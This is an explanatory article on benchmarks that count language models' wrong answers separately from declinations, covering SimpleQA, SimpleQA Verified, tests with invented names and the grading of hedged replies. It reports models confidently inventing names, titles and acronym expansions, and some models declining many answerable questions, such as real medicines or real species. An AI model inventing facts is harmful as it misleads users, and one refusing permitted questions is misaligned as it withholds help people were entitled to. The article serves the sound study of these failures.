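# Hallucination Rate and Declination Rate as Separate Measures of Failed Recall in Language Models

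## Two ways to fail a question about a name

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn facts during training and can repeat many of them without looking anything up, but they fail to recall many others. When a model fails, it may give a false answer, which researchers usually call a hallucination, or reply that it does not know. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for comparing models) record only whether each answer was right, so both failures score zero. A few benchmark makers count them separately, reporting a hallucination rate for false answers and a declination rate for replies that give no answer.

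The difference is easiest to see on a closed-book question, which the model must answer from what it learned in training, without a search engine or documents. Search would leave almost no failures to sort. When Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) let models use tools on the 1,000 short factual questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, the models scored nearly perfectly.

### Three outcomes

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. One question is who received the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The answer is Michio Sugeno.

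If a model replies "Michio Sugeno", perhaps with a sentence about the award, the answer is correct because it contains the name in the answer key and nothing that contradicts it.

Suppose instead the model replies "John Hopfield". This is a wrong answer, meaning one that is specific and false. Under the grading rules of Wei and colleagues, the hedged reply "I think it was John Hopfield, but I'm not sure" is equally wrong.

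The model may instead reply "I don't know" or tell the user to look the award up. Either reply is a declination, which gives no specific answer that could be false.

A response is an attempt if it gives an answer, whether correct or wrong. Failed recall includes both wrong answers and declinations, since in either case the question had an answer that the response did not supply. Some test makers add another category, such as "partially correct" in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which is for replies that are accurate but not detailed enough, like "25" where the answer key has "24.8".

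Declinations go by several names. Wei and colleagues call them "not attempted". Haas and colleagues use the same label for the grade, but they label the column in their results "hedged" and elsewhere write "punting". Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, call such responses "avoidant" and list hedging, refusal and evasiveness as other words for the same behaviour. "Abstention" is probably the most common term in research papers.

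These words differ slightly in meaning. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts a refusal to help with something harmful as abstention. It also has a category of partial abstention, for muddled replies in which the model first says it cannot answer and then suggests an answer anyway. A question about an engineering award hardly involves harm, so a declination there most likely means that the model lacked the fact or was unsure of it. The reason is less clear when the question is about a private individual, because a model may withhold a birthplace to protect privacy, and a count of declinations alone does not separate that case from ignorance.

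In everyday use, "hallucination" suggests a confident invention, but the benchmarks count any wrong answer, even a tentative one. The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by the questions a model failed to get fully right, while OpenAI divides them by all questions, so the same responses can produce two very different rates.

### Nearly equal accuracy, very different failures

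Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It is a good measure of how often a user gets the right name, but it doesn't show what the user gets the rest of the time.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly, and the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, so o4-mini would rank slightly higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy. But o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 75% of the questions and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a wrong answer to 26% and declined 52%. Over 4,326 questions, that is roughly 3,200 wrong answers from o4-mini and 1,100 from gpt-5-thinking-mini.

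Users had more reason to trust a specific answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini, which was right nearly half the time, than one from o4-mini, which was right about one time in four. But gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a specific answer to fewer than half of the questions.

Two other papers report results for what is evidently the same pair of models, and both call the newer one GPT-5 mini. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, who had also contributed to the OpenAI article, reran SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Haas and colleagues at Google used their own cleaned-up selection of its questions. They do not report the share of wrong answers, but it can be calculated by subtraction.

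| Measurement | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Kalai and colleagues, SimpleQA | GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Haas and colleagues, SimpleQA Verified | GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |
| | o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% |

The exact rates vary between measurements. The newer model's declination rate differs by eleven points between the first two, even though both used SimpleQA, so a single run gives only an approximate rate. The difference between the models is far larger than this variation and has the same direction in every measurement. The figures illustrate how two models with similar accuracy can fail differently. Both models date from 2025, so the figures are no guide to current ones.

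The model o4-mini does appear to decline some questions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's documentation for two other models, reports that o4-mini had an accuracy of 35.6% and a hallucination rate of 36.1% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. If both figures are shares of all questions, as they appear to be, about 28% of the responses were neither right nor wrong, compared with under 2% for SimpleQA in the same document. A declination rate therefore describes a model on a particular set of questions, under particular conditions, and it can change a great deal when the questions do.

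### Why the two failures need separate counts

Someone who is wrongly told that John Hopfield won the award in 2010 has no reason to keep looking, and may repeat the error in a biography or a grant application. A reader who gets "I don't know" loses a few seconds but knows that the question is still unanswered.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people could tell when models' answers were wrong. The models came from three families released up to 2023, and the tasks ranged from addition to science questions; one asked for the largest city within a given distance of another. The early models often avoided the question. The larger ones, which developers had also trained further to follow instructions, much more often gave plausible but wrong answers, and on difficult questions people frequently overlooked the mistakes. Those models are old and most of the tasks were not about names, but the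 finding is still relevant here because a false answer does more harm than a missing one if readers cannot reliably tell it from a true one.

OpenAI ranks a correct answer best, no answer next and a wrong answer last. Kalai and colleagues point out that this ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which depends on the use. They contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which is a nuisance, with a more serious error, a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

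Declining also has a drawback, because the model may withhold an answer it could have got right. Kalai and colleagues provide a way to estimate how often this happens. In a second run, they told the model with each question that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess if unsure. GPT-5 mini then declined 1.5% of the questions instead of 63.2%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

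About 62 questions in every hundred went from declined to attempted, while correct answers rose by about 6 and wrong ones by about 56. So declining had prevented roughly nine or ten wrong answers for each right one it prevented. This estimate assumes that the other answers stayed the same. A few of the extra correct answers were surely lucky guesses, so the true loss of knowledge from declining was probably a little smaller. Declining is probably better for someone who needs a footnote, but someone who only wants a lead to check might prefer the guesses.

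In the same run, when instructed to guess, o4-mini answered 20.2% of questions correctly, slightly less than GPT-5 mini. Its narrow lead in ordinary accuracy seems to have come from guessing more often rather than from storing more facts.

How well a model chooses when to decline depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives many answers with 75% confidence, about 75% of them will be correct. A model that knows very few names can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low when its answers are likely to be wrong.

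### Why names make good test material

A page of biography is hard to check because it may contain dozens of factual claims, some true, some false and some too vague to judge. A name is a single claim that a grader can quickly compare with an answer key. That is why Wei and colleagues restricted SimpleQA to questions with one indisputable answer, and why Jackson and colleagues require short, exact answers such as names, dates, numbers and places.

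Wei and colleagues count 24.1% of SimpleQA's answers as people and 9.9% as places. Many of the questions that call for a date or a number are also about a named person or thing. One asks when Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" went gold. To answer, a model has to recall something about that album, because it can't work out the day from general knowledge of country music.

One-line answers are convenient, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does well on them won't necessarily write an accurate page. Shared names are another problem. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a short overview of a person or thing along with three specific facts. It adds identifying details to the name, so a question about Robin Williams includes the years 1951–2014. Without such details, a model might accurately describe the wrong Robin Williams.

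A wrong name also looks like a right one to a reader who does not already know the answer. Readers can notice a garbled sentence or redo a sum, but "John Hopfield" is as fluent and believable as "Michio Sugeno". OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai, and it confidently produced three different titles, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, and none declined. Without a reference book, the errors became visible only when several answers were compared, and most users ask only once.

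Finally, names range from famous to almost unrecorded. Einstein's birthday appears in countless documents. The birthday of someone who never held public office or wrote a book may appear in only one obituary, and a model trained on that obituary once, or never, has little basis for an answer. Test makers can control the difficulty of their questions by choosing better-known or more obscure names. Robertson and colleagues draw people and things at random from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, and estimate how well known each one is from measures such as page views, the length of its encyclopedia entry and the number of links to it.

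Separate counts are most useful when the names are obscure. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, so a test full of capitals would show few failures of either kind. As the names get more obscure, models answer correctly less often and instead invent a name or decline.

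## The questions asked and the permission to decline

Whether a model should decline a question depends on whether the question has an answer. "I don't know" is failed recall when the question is about a real person and the benchmark maker has a recorded answer, but it is the correct response when the benchmark maker invented the person, because there is nothing to recall.

A multiple-choice test in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) has two versions of each of its 194 questions about Arctic science, both with an option to abstain. One version includes the right answer, so abstaining is an error. The other replaces the right answer with another wrong one, so only abstaining earns credit. Most tests about names use just one kind of question, so readers have to check which kind it is before they can tell whether a high declination rate is good or bad.

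### Real names with recorded answers

OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write the questions for SimpleQA, along with an answer to each and a link to a page that supported it. Wei and colleagues wanted indisputable answers that would not change over time. The question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for instance, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask which city or which company. One acceptable question asks for the full name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira).

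A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two different websites. That left the 4,326 questions in the published set.

Because two people independently found the same answer to each question online, a model that declines has most likely failed to learn the fact or to retrieve it. Occasionally, though, the question is faulty. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and 56 of the answers did not seem to match the key. In 15 cases the automatic grader had misjudged a good answer, and in 13 the third trainer had made a mistake. The other 28 questions were faulty, so Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate of the whole set at about 3%. Some were ambiguous, such as a question about the distance between two cities that did not specify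 driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed, such as on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

Three percent of SimpleQA is about 130 questions. Even a model that knew every fact would probably have some of these marked wrong. This hardly matters for a model that answers 75% of the questions incorrectly, but it matters more for one that answers 5% incorrectly.

### How hard questions raise both failure rates

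SimpleQA is deliberately harder than an ordinary sample of factual questions. While writing each question, the trainer saw responses from four OpenAI models and had to find at least one response incorrect or write a new question. All four models were versions of GPT-4 until near the end, when GPT-3.5 replaced one of them to make the questions slightly easier. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives a looser version of the rule, in which most questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate.

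A declination did not satisfy the rule, so the trainer would have had to drop a question if all four models had replied that they did not know. Every question in the set had therefore already drawn a false answer from an OpenAI model, which may make OpenAI's models of that period look somewhat worse than their competitors. Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models as a check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the questions were evidently hard for other companies' models too.

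Choosing harder questions raises both failure rates even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 ordinary questions correctly, answers 15 wrongly and declines 5. If the test maker removes 60 of the questions it got right, 40 remain: 20 correct, 15 wrong and 5 declined. The share of wrong answers rises from 15% to 37.5%, and the declination rate from 5% to 12.5%.

In real models, the ratio of wrong answers to declined questions changes as questions get harder. On SimpleQA's hard questions in 2024, GPT-4o answered 60.8% incorrectly and declined 1.0%, while Claude 3 Opus answered 36.9% incorrectly and declined 39.6%.

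Other test makers also select for difficulty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 closed-book questions on subjects that interest many users. Wikipedia contains all the answers, but the test makers chose questions that were hard for a group of open-source models. Jackson and colleagues test their questions on models from many laboratories. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm where they work, removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. A hallucination rate of 60% on any of these tests does not mean that a model is wrong about 60% of what people ask it.

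### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. One fault they found was repetition. In the original set, 119 questions asked when municipalities in Colombia were founded. A model that knew nothing about this one subject would fail 119 times, and whether it guessed or declined would affect its overall hallucination and declination rates.

Haas and colleagues first kept only one question per source document, which left 3,095, and then removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664. They removed another 809 that relied on websites whose publishers restrict AI developers' use of their pages. Balancing the topics and types of answer reduced the set to 1,218. They then removed ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources, which left 1,073, and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For instance, the reference answer for the number of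 UN volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, but any figure from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct.

The research group Epoch AI (2026) runs its own version of the test and reports that 20% of the answers are people, down from 24.1% in the original, and 22% are dates, down from 32.8%.

Removing bad questions makes a test easier, so Haas and colleagues selected for difficulty again. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Finally, they dropped 73 questions that all three had answered correctly. The average score across models barely changed, because this selection roughly offset the effect of removing bad questions.

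Some individual scores did change. On the combined score that Haas and colleagues use, GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o helped pick the questions, as did a predecessor of the two Claude models, so part of these three models' losses may come from the selection. The Gemini models fit this explanation less well, since none of their scores fell significantly.

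### Invented names

Questions about real names cannot test whether a model recognises that there is nothing to know. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on real and invented names separately.

A language model wrote 5,000 short, answerable questions from Wikipedia pages, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". It wrote new questions for each run so that developers could not train on them. Any declination counted as a "false refusal", because the models being tested were assumed to have learned from Wikipedia.

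Bang and colleagues invented 8,000 names, including the supposed animal *Penapis lusitanica*, by mixing words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. Language models made up another 1,950 businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The researchers checked databases or searched the web to make sure the names did not exist, then asked each model they were testing to describe the thing named. A response that treated the thing as real counted as a "false acceptance".

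| Model | Declined real questions | Wrong when it answered real questions | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 51.3% | 69.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 75.5% | 90.9% | 76.1% |

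These models date from 2024, but the pattern still shows why neither test is enough by itself. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few invented names, but it also declined 83% of the questions about real things. The first result alone doesn't show good judgement, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on invented names.

A model that often declines real questions may still accept invented names. Claude 3 Haiku declined almost two thirds of the real questions but accepted 69% of the invented species and medicines. One possible reason is that a Latin-looking name is informative even when it is fake. A model can place *Koponeniella brandegeei* in the genus *Koponeniella* from the name alone. One Claude model did, and added that it was a flowering plant native to Mexico. Bang and colleagues found that when the Claude models accepted such names, their replies often sounded unsure.

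A model can also reject an invented name for the wrong reason. The Gemma models declined to describe the invented medicines, but they declined to give information about real ones too, so their correct responses in that category are no evidence that they could tell a real drug from a fake one.

Bang and colleagues also sorted the Wikipedia questions by page prominence. The Llama and Claude models declined more often on obscure pages. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet were wrong more often when they did answer questions about those pages. Llama 3.1 405B's error rate among the questions it answered stayed fairly steady across difficulty levels, so it gave fewer correct answers on obscure pages mainly because it declined more often.

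### Fabricated microbes

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of invented names on 57 models released between 2023 and 2025. They wanted to know whether biologists could use language models to fill gaps in databases of bacteria, where a made-up entry could mislead later research.

The test used 200 invented names for bacterial species, in four equal groups. The first group paired English words, as in "Amber Field", and the second used pseudo-Latin inventions such as *Solispira lumina*. The third combined a real genus with an invented species name, as in *Mycobacterium ferrum*, and the fourth combined an invented genus with a real species name, as in *Temporibacter coli*. The models' instructions were to rate how much they knew about each species as limited, moderate or extensive, and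 to reply "NA" if the name was not that of a real or recognised species.

Across 11,399 responses, the models correctly rejected the name 66% of the time and gave it one of the three knowledge ratings 33.6% of the time. The few remaining runs produced no usable result. The share of names wrongly rated ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B.

Münch and colleagues call all of these ratings hallucinations, but the models did not have to state any facts about the species. A model that rated its knowledge of *Mycobacterium ferrum* as "limited" made a milder mistake than one that described the bacterium's shape and habitat. The 33.6% is best read as the share of invented names that models accepted as real.

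GPT-5 nano's near-perfect result with fake species came partly from a general readiness to decline. When Münch and colleagues used real species, it replied "NA" about twice as often as most other models did. Despite its success with fake species, it often answered questions about real facts incorrectly. Subtracting its correct answers and declinations from the total in the results of Haas and colleagues leaves wrong answers to 32% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified.

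### Altered names

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three recent models in October 2026 on the names of 995 public figures, chosen from the most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia. They paired each name with several others, including a synthetic name unconnected to the person and a "near miss", a misspelling one edit away from the real name. For each name, they asked the model whether it knew of a specific real person with exactly that name, and told it to answer "unknown" rather than guess if it did not.

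| Model | Recognised the public figure | Claimed to know a synthetic name | Linked a near miss to the public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% | 79.2% |

All three models usually answered that they did not recognise the synthetic names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise the fewest, but it also failed to recognise more real celebrities than either of the other models. This would be expected if it required more confidence before claiming to recognise anyone, though the data cannot rule out that it had learned about fewer of the celebrities.

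Some of the claims about synthetic names may have been true. Wang and Song excluded a name only if it belonged to someone prominent in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They counted a person as prominent if their entry linked to ten or more pages on Wikipedia and similar sites. The name of a minor author or local politician could pass that filter, and a model that recognised it would have been right. So 5% to 20% is probably an upper estimate of how often the models made up a person.

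The prompt had a separate field where the model could name a well-known person whose name closely resembled the one given. A model could answer "unknown" for a misspelled name and still suggest the celebrity, which is a helpful response to a typing error. The high numbers for near misses are therefore not error rates. The experiment does not establish how often a model, asked an ordinary question with a misspelled name, would answer about the celebrity without mentioning the change.

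### What the instructions say about declining

Test makers choose the names and decide what to tell the model about declining. Their instructions range from encouraging it to ruling it out almost entirely.

| Test | Instruction about declining |
|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues, questions from Wikipedia | None; the model sees only the question |
| Jackson and colleagues, AA-Omniscience | Admit not knowing, because that is better than a wrong answer |
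| Epoch AI, SimpleQA Verified | Guess, because a wrong answer carries no penalty |
| Münch and colleagues, invented microbes | Reply "NA" if the species is not real or no information is available |
| Wang and Song, public figures | Reply "unknown" if no person with exactly that name comes to mind |

Jackson and colleagues say they told models to answer only if confident, but their prompt sets no level of confidence. They ask the model to be clear when it does not know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". With this prompt, one model might answer at 50% confidence and another only at 90%.

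Epoch AI takes the opposite approach. Since August 2026, it has followed each question with a short message that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for the model's best guess. It chose this wording after trying nine instructions and the bare question on 12 models.

When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of SimpleQA Verified questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, adding an instruction to guess reduced the average declination rate from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI then withdrew the old scores.

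This change makes sense for Epoch AI because it reports only accuracy. A model that declines 82% of the questions cannot get more than 18% right, however many facts it has learned. But the change removes almost all information about when a model would decline. Nearly every failure becomes a wrong answer, so the share of wrong answers is roughly 100% minus accuracy.

Telling a model to guess would make no sense with invented names, since any guess would be wrong. Offering "NA" or "unknown" as an answer makes the correct response easier to give, though some models hardly use it. In an earlier comparison of prompts, Münch and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B accepted 98% of the invented microbes under their shortest prompt. Under a longer prompt that explicitly told it to answer "NA" for unreal species, it still accepted 97.5%. The most detailed prompt, which defined each level of knowledge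 by criteria such as the number of published articles, lowered the rate to 74%.

### Why rates under different instructions are not comparable

Changing only the instructions can greatly change how often a model answers the same questions wrongly. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 20.8% to 76.7% when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. A reader who didn't know about the instructions might think the figures came from two different models, one much more prone to guessing.

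A model can lower its hallucination rate without making good decisions about when to decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that a model could do this by withholding answers at random. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. If it instead declined half of them at random, it would give about 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Wrong answers would fall from 60% of the questions to about 30%, but each answer a user received would still have only a 40% chance of being right.

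Zhang and colleagues also imagine one model that answers 5% of the questions, with 99% of those answers correct, and another that answers 80%, with 90% correct. The first model gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second model might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues compare error rates at the same coverage, the share of questions answered, to find out which model is better at choosing when to answer.

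The instruction's effect differs too much between models to correct for by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Epoch AI's message could reduce Gemini 3.1 Pro's declination rate by at most 2 percentage points, because that rate was only 2% to begin with, but it could reduce Claude Haiku 4.5's by up to 82 points.

Another experiment by Wang and Song shows that the effect of a prompt can be hard to predict from its wording. They gave models a short text that mentioned a celebrity's name but no occupation, and asked them to label the person's occupation from the text alone. The correct response was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's real occupation 17.0% of the time, and this rate rose by 8.7 percentage points when Wang and Song added a warning that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at or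 very near zero with and without the warning. Labelling a text is a different task from recalling a fact, but the warning made GPT-5.6 Luna decline less often even though it seems to call for more care.

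## Sorting responses into correct, wrong and declined

A grader classifies each response as correct, wrong or a declination. Most benchmark makers use another language model as the grader, because they have thousands of questions and dozens of models to test. Plain answers and a plain "I don't know" are easy to sort. The grading rules matter most for responses in between, and these rules differ between benchmarks.

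### How SimpleQA's grader works

To grade a model's response to a SimpleQA question, a program puts the question, the reference answer and the response into a fixed prompt that contains worked examples of each grade. It sends the prompt to a ChatGPT model, which returns A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted. The grader compares the response with the reference answer and does not check other sources.

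Wei and colleagues explain the three grades using the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Rule | Example responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst"; his name with the minutes of his two goals |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively | "Virgil van Dijk"; "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
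| Not attempted | Lacks the full reference answer but does not contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question"; advice to search the internet |

A response that correctly names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is graded incorrect, because the second name contradicts the reference answer. Adding "I am not totally sure" does not change the grade. A hedged response still gets full credit if everything in it is right. For example, a model asked for the names of Barack Obama's children can say that most people would answer Malia and Sasha but that it would have to double-check.

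A response that declines to answer can also be marked incorrect if it includes a false statement. In another example from the prompt, the response declines to name Obama's children but says he has three. He has two, so the response is incorrect. With the right number, it would have been graded "not attempted".

The grader can miss false details that have no bearing on the reference answer. For example, a response that names the right goalscorer but gives the wrong minutes for the goals would probably be marked correct, because the reference answer contains only a name. The hallucination rate therefore mostly measures errors in the fact that the question asked for.

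In what they call an informal check of the grader, Wei and colleagues read 100 responses with each grade and disagreed with only two of the 300 grades. The grader did worse on a human trainer's answers to some of the questions, where more than a quarter of the answers it rejected were correct. Like faulty questions, grading mistakes matter most for a model that is rarely wrong.

Graders can also misjudge whether a model has declined. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a person checked GPT-4o-mini's abstention grades for 100 responses and disagreed with 16. In 10 of those cases, GPT-4o-mini had labelled the response an abstention and the person did not. If the other six went the opposite way, the grader overstated the declination rate by about four percentage points.

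Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models, including GPT-5. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched from a later Gemini model to GPT-5.6 Luna and changed the graders of two other tests at the same time. Most models' scores on the firm's combined index changed by less than a point. AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index, so hallucination rates on the test may have changed more.

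### One hedged answer under four rules

Suppose a model is asked who won the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award and replies, "I'm not sure, but it may be John Hopfield." Hopfield did not win it, so Wei and colleagues count the answer as wrong.

Jackson and colleagues would probably count a response that says "I'm not sure" and then guesses as a declination, because their "not attempted" category includes responses in which the model says it does not know and then guesses. In their example, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology. The model replies that it is not aware of who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grade is still "not attempted". A grader might treat "I'm not sure" differently, since it is a weaker admission than "I am not aware". Their "partially correct" category, which also covers excess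 detail such as $28.1 million when the answer key has $28 million, is more useful for numbers than for names.

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about 3,000 invented people, companies and other things, for which no answer could be right. They gave a grader the question and the response, and it labeled the response a "hallucination" or a "refusal". Any specific guess counted as a hallucination, even with a hedge, as in "I am not sure, but his name might be John". For questions about real names, they also gave the grader a reference answer and added a "correct" category, but a hedged wrong name still counted as a hallucination.

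A fourth method finds declinations without relying on a language model's judgement. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems remember a simulated patient's earlier conversations, so its questions are not closed-book, but its method of finding declinations would work on any test. A program searches the incorrect responses for phrases meaning that the information was not found, that the answer cannot be determined or that there is too little information. Any incorrect response without such a phrase counts as a hallucination. The Hopfield reply would probably count as one, because "I'm not sure" does not fit any of these descriptions.

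The choice of rule can change both rates a great deal. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about real names. It gives 40 right names and 20 wrong ones without hedging, and declines 10 questions outright. It hedges on the other 30, giving the right name in 6 cases and a wrong one in 24.

| Rule | Hedged wrong name | Hedged right name | Wrong answers | Declinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Wrong | Correct | 44% | 10% |
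| Lu and colleagues, real names | Wrong | Correct | 44% | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | Probably wrong | Correct | 44% | 10% |
| Jackson and colleagues | Probably declined | Probably declined | 20% | 40% |

The last rule cuts the share of wrong answers by more than half and quadruples the declination rate, although the responses are the same. It also lowers accuracy from 46% to 40%, because the six hedged right names no longer count as correct. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because Jackson and colleagues tell models to reply with just the answer, which discourages hedging.

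Neither treatment of hedges is clearly better. A reader who sees "I'm not sure" has some warning, which is a reason not to count the response as an ordinary wrong answer. But the reader has still received a false name, and may remember it and forget the warning.

### How well phrase matching works

Phrase matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Lu and colleagues compared it with their language-model grader on 24,000 responses about invented names, and the two methods agreed on 96.4%. Phrase matching caught 94.3% of the responses the grader classified as refusals. It counted the rest as hallucinations, presumably because the models had declined in words not on the phrase list.

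This setting favoured phrase matching because Lu and colleagues had asked for a single short phrase. Longer replies are more likely to contain a listed refusal phrase by accident. For example, a program searching for "could not find" would classify "I could not find a record of the ceremony, but the winner was John Hopfield" as a refusal, even though it gives a definite answer.

Responses about invented names are also easier for a language model to grade than responses about real ones. Lu and colleagues checked samples of both by hand and agreed with the grader on all 200 responses about invented names, but on only 83.3% of 120 responses about real names. For real names, the grader had to compare each answer with a reference, and the sample deliberately included kinds of question whose answers can be ambiguous or change over time. For example, a company may have changed its chief executive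 since the researchers compiled the answer key. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some responses graded as hallucinations may be valid.

### Problems with grading names

A person can have several correct names. If the answer key has "Mark Twain" and the model replies "Samuel Clemens", the grader has to recognize that both names refer to the same man. Test makers can list alternatives, but they will miss some. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test about early literacy, found gaps in its lists of accepted answers when many models kept giving the same valid synonym.

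They use three graders from different companies and take the majority verdict, which protects against one grader's quirks but helps less when the answer key is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that averaging has this limit, because graders who rely on the same reference answer will all tend to mark down a correct answer that it omits. For names, this means correct answers are counted as wrong, which raises the hallucination rate without changing the declination rate.

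Spelling is a particular problem for names from languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. Wei and colleagues tell their grader to overlook typing errors when the name is clearly the same, so for "Hyung Won Chung" it should accept "Hyungwon Chung", "Hyoong Won Choong" and "Hyun Won Chung". This is sensible for a name with several common spellings, but "Hyun" and "Hyung" can be different syllables in Korean, so a lenient grader could occasionally accept another person's name. Jackson and colleagues use nearly the same instruction but are stricter about software versions, marking "1.5" wrong if the answer key has "1.5.0".

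Both teams accept part of a name when the question makes the rest obvious, such as "Michelle" for the name of Barack Obama's wife. Neither prompt has an example of a surname alone. "Sugeno" would probably pass as the winner of the Rosenblatt Award, but "Curie" would be a poor answer to a question about a Nobel Prize, because Marie, Pierre and their daughter Irène all won one. Question writers can avoid the problem by asking for a first and last name, as SimpleQA does for the woman Bernard Comrie married.

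Two people with the same name can cause grading errors in either direction. A grader will reject a true answer about the wrong Robin Williams. If the answer is "John Williams", a model that has confused the film composer with the classical guitarist will get credit, since the grader checks only the name. Even invented names can belong to someone. Lu and colleagues searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for the names they invented and flagged only 5 of the 3,000 questions, all about superheroes such as "Captain Lake". But one of their invented people is called Emily Brown, and many real Emily Browns must be in neither database.

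Finally, a model may list several candidates. Jackson and colleagues count the reply about Goldman and Ginet as a declination. Wei and colleagues would probably mark it wrong, since they mark a response wrong when it offers three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters and one pair is right. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the grader had only two options and was told to choose "correct" if any part of the response matched the right answer, so it would probably mark the same reply correct. Under that rule, a model that habitually listed five candidates could seem to know far more names than it does.

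### Declinations that are not due to ignorance

Lu and colleagues list three gaps in knowledge that could lead a model to decline a question about a real name. The model may have learned nothing about the subject. It may have learned about the subject, but the fact in question was missing from its training data. Or the fact was in the data, but the model did not learn it. Because they could not tell which gap applied, they left refusals out when they measured accuracy on real names.

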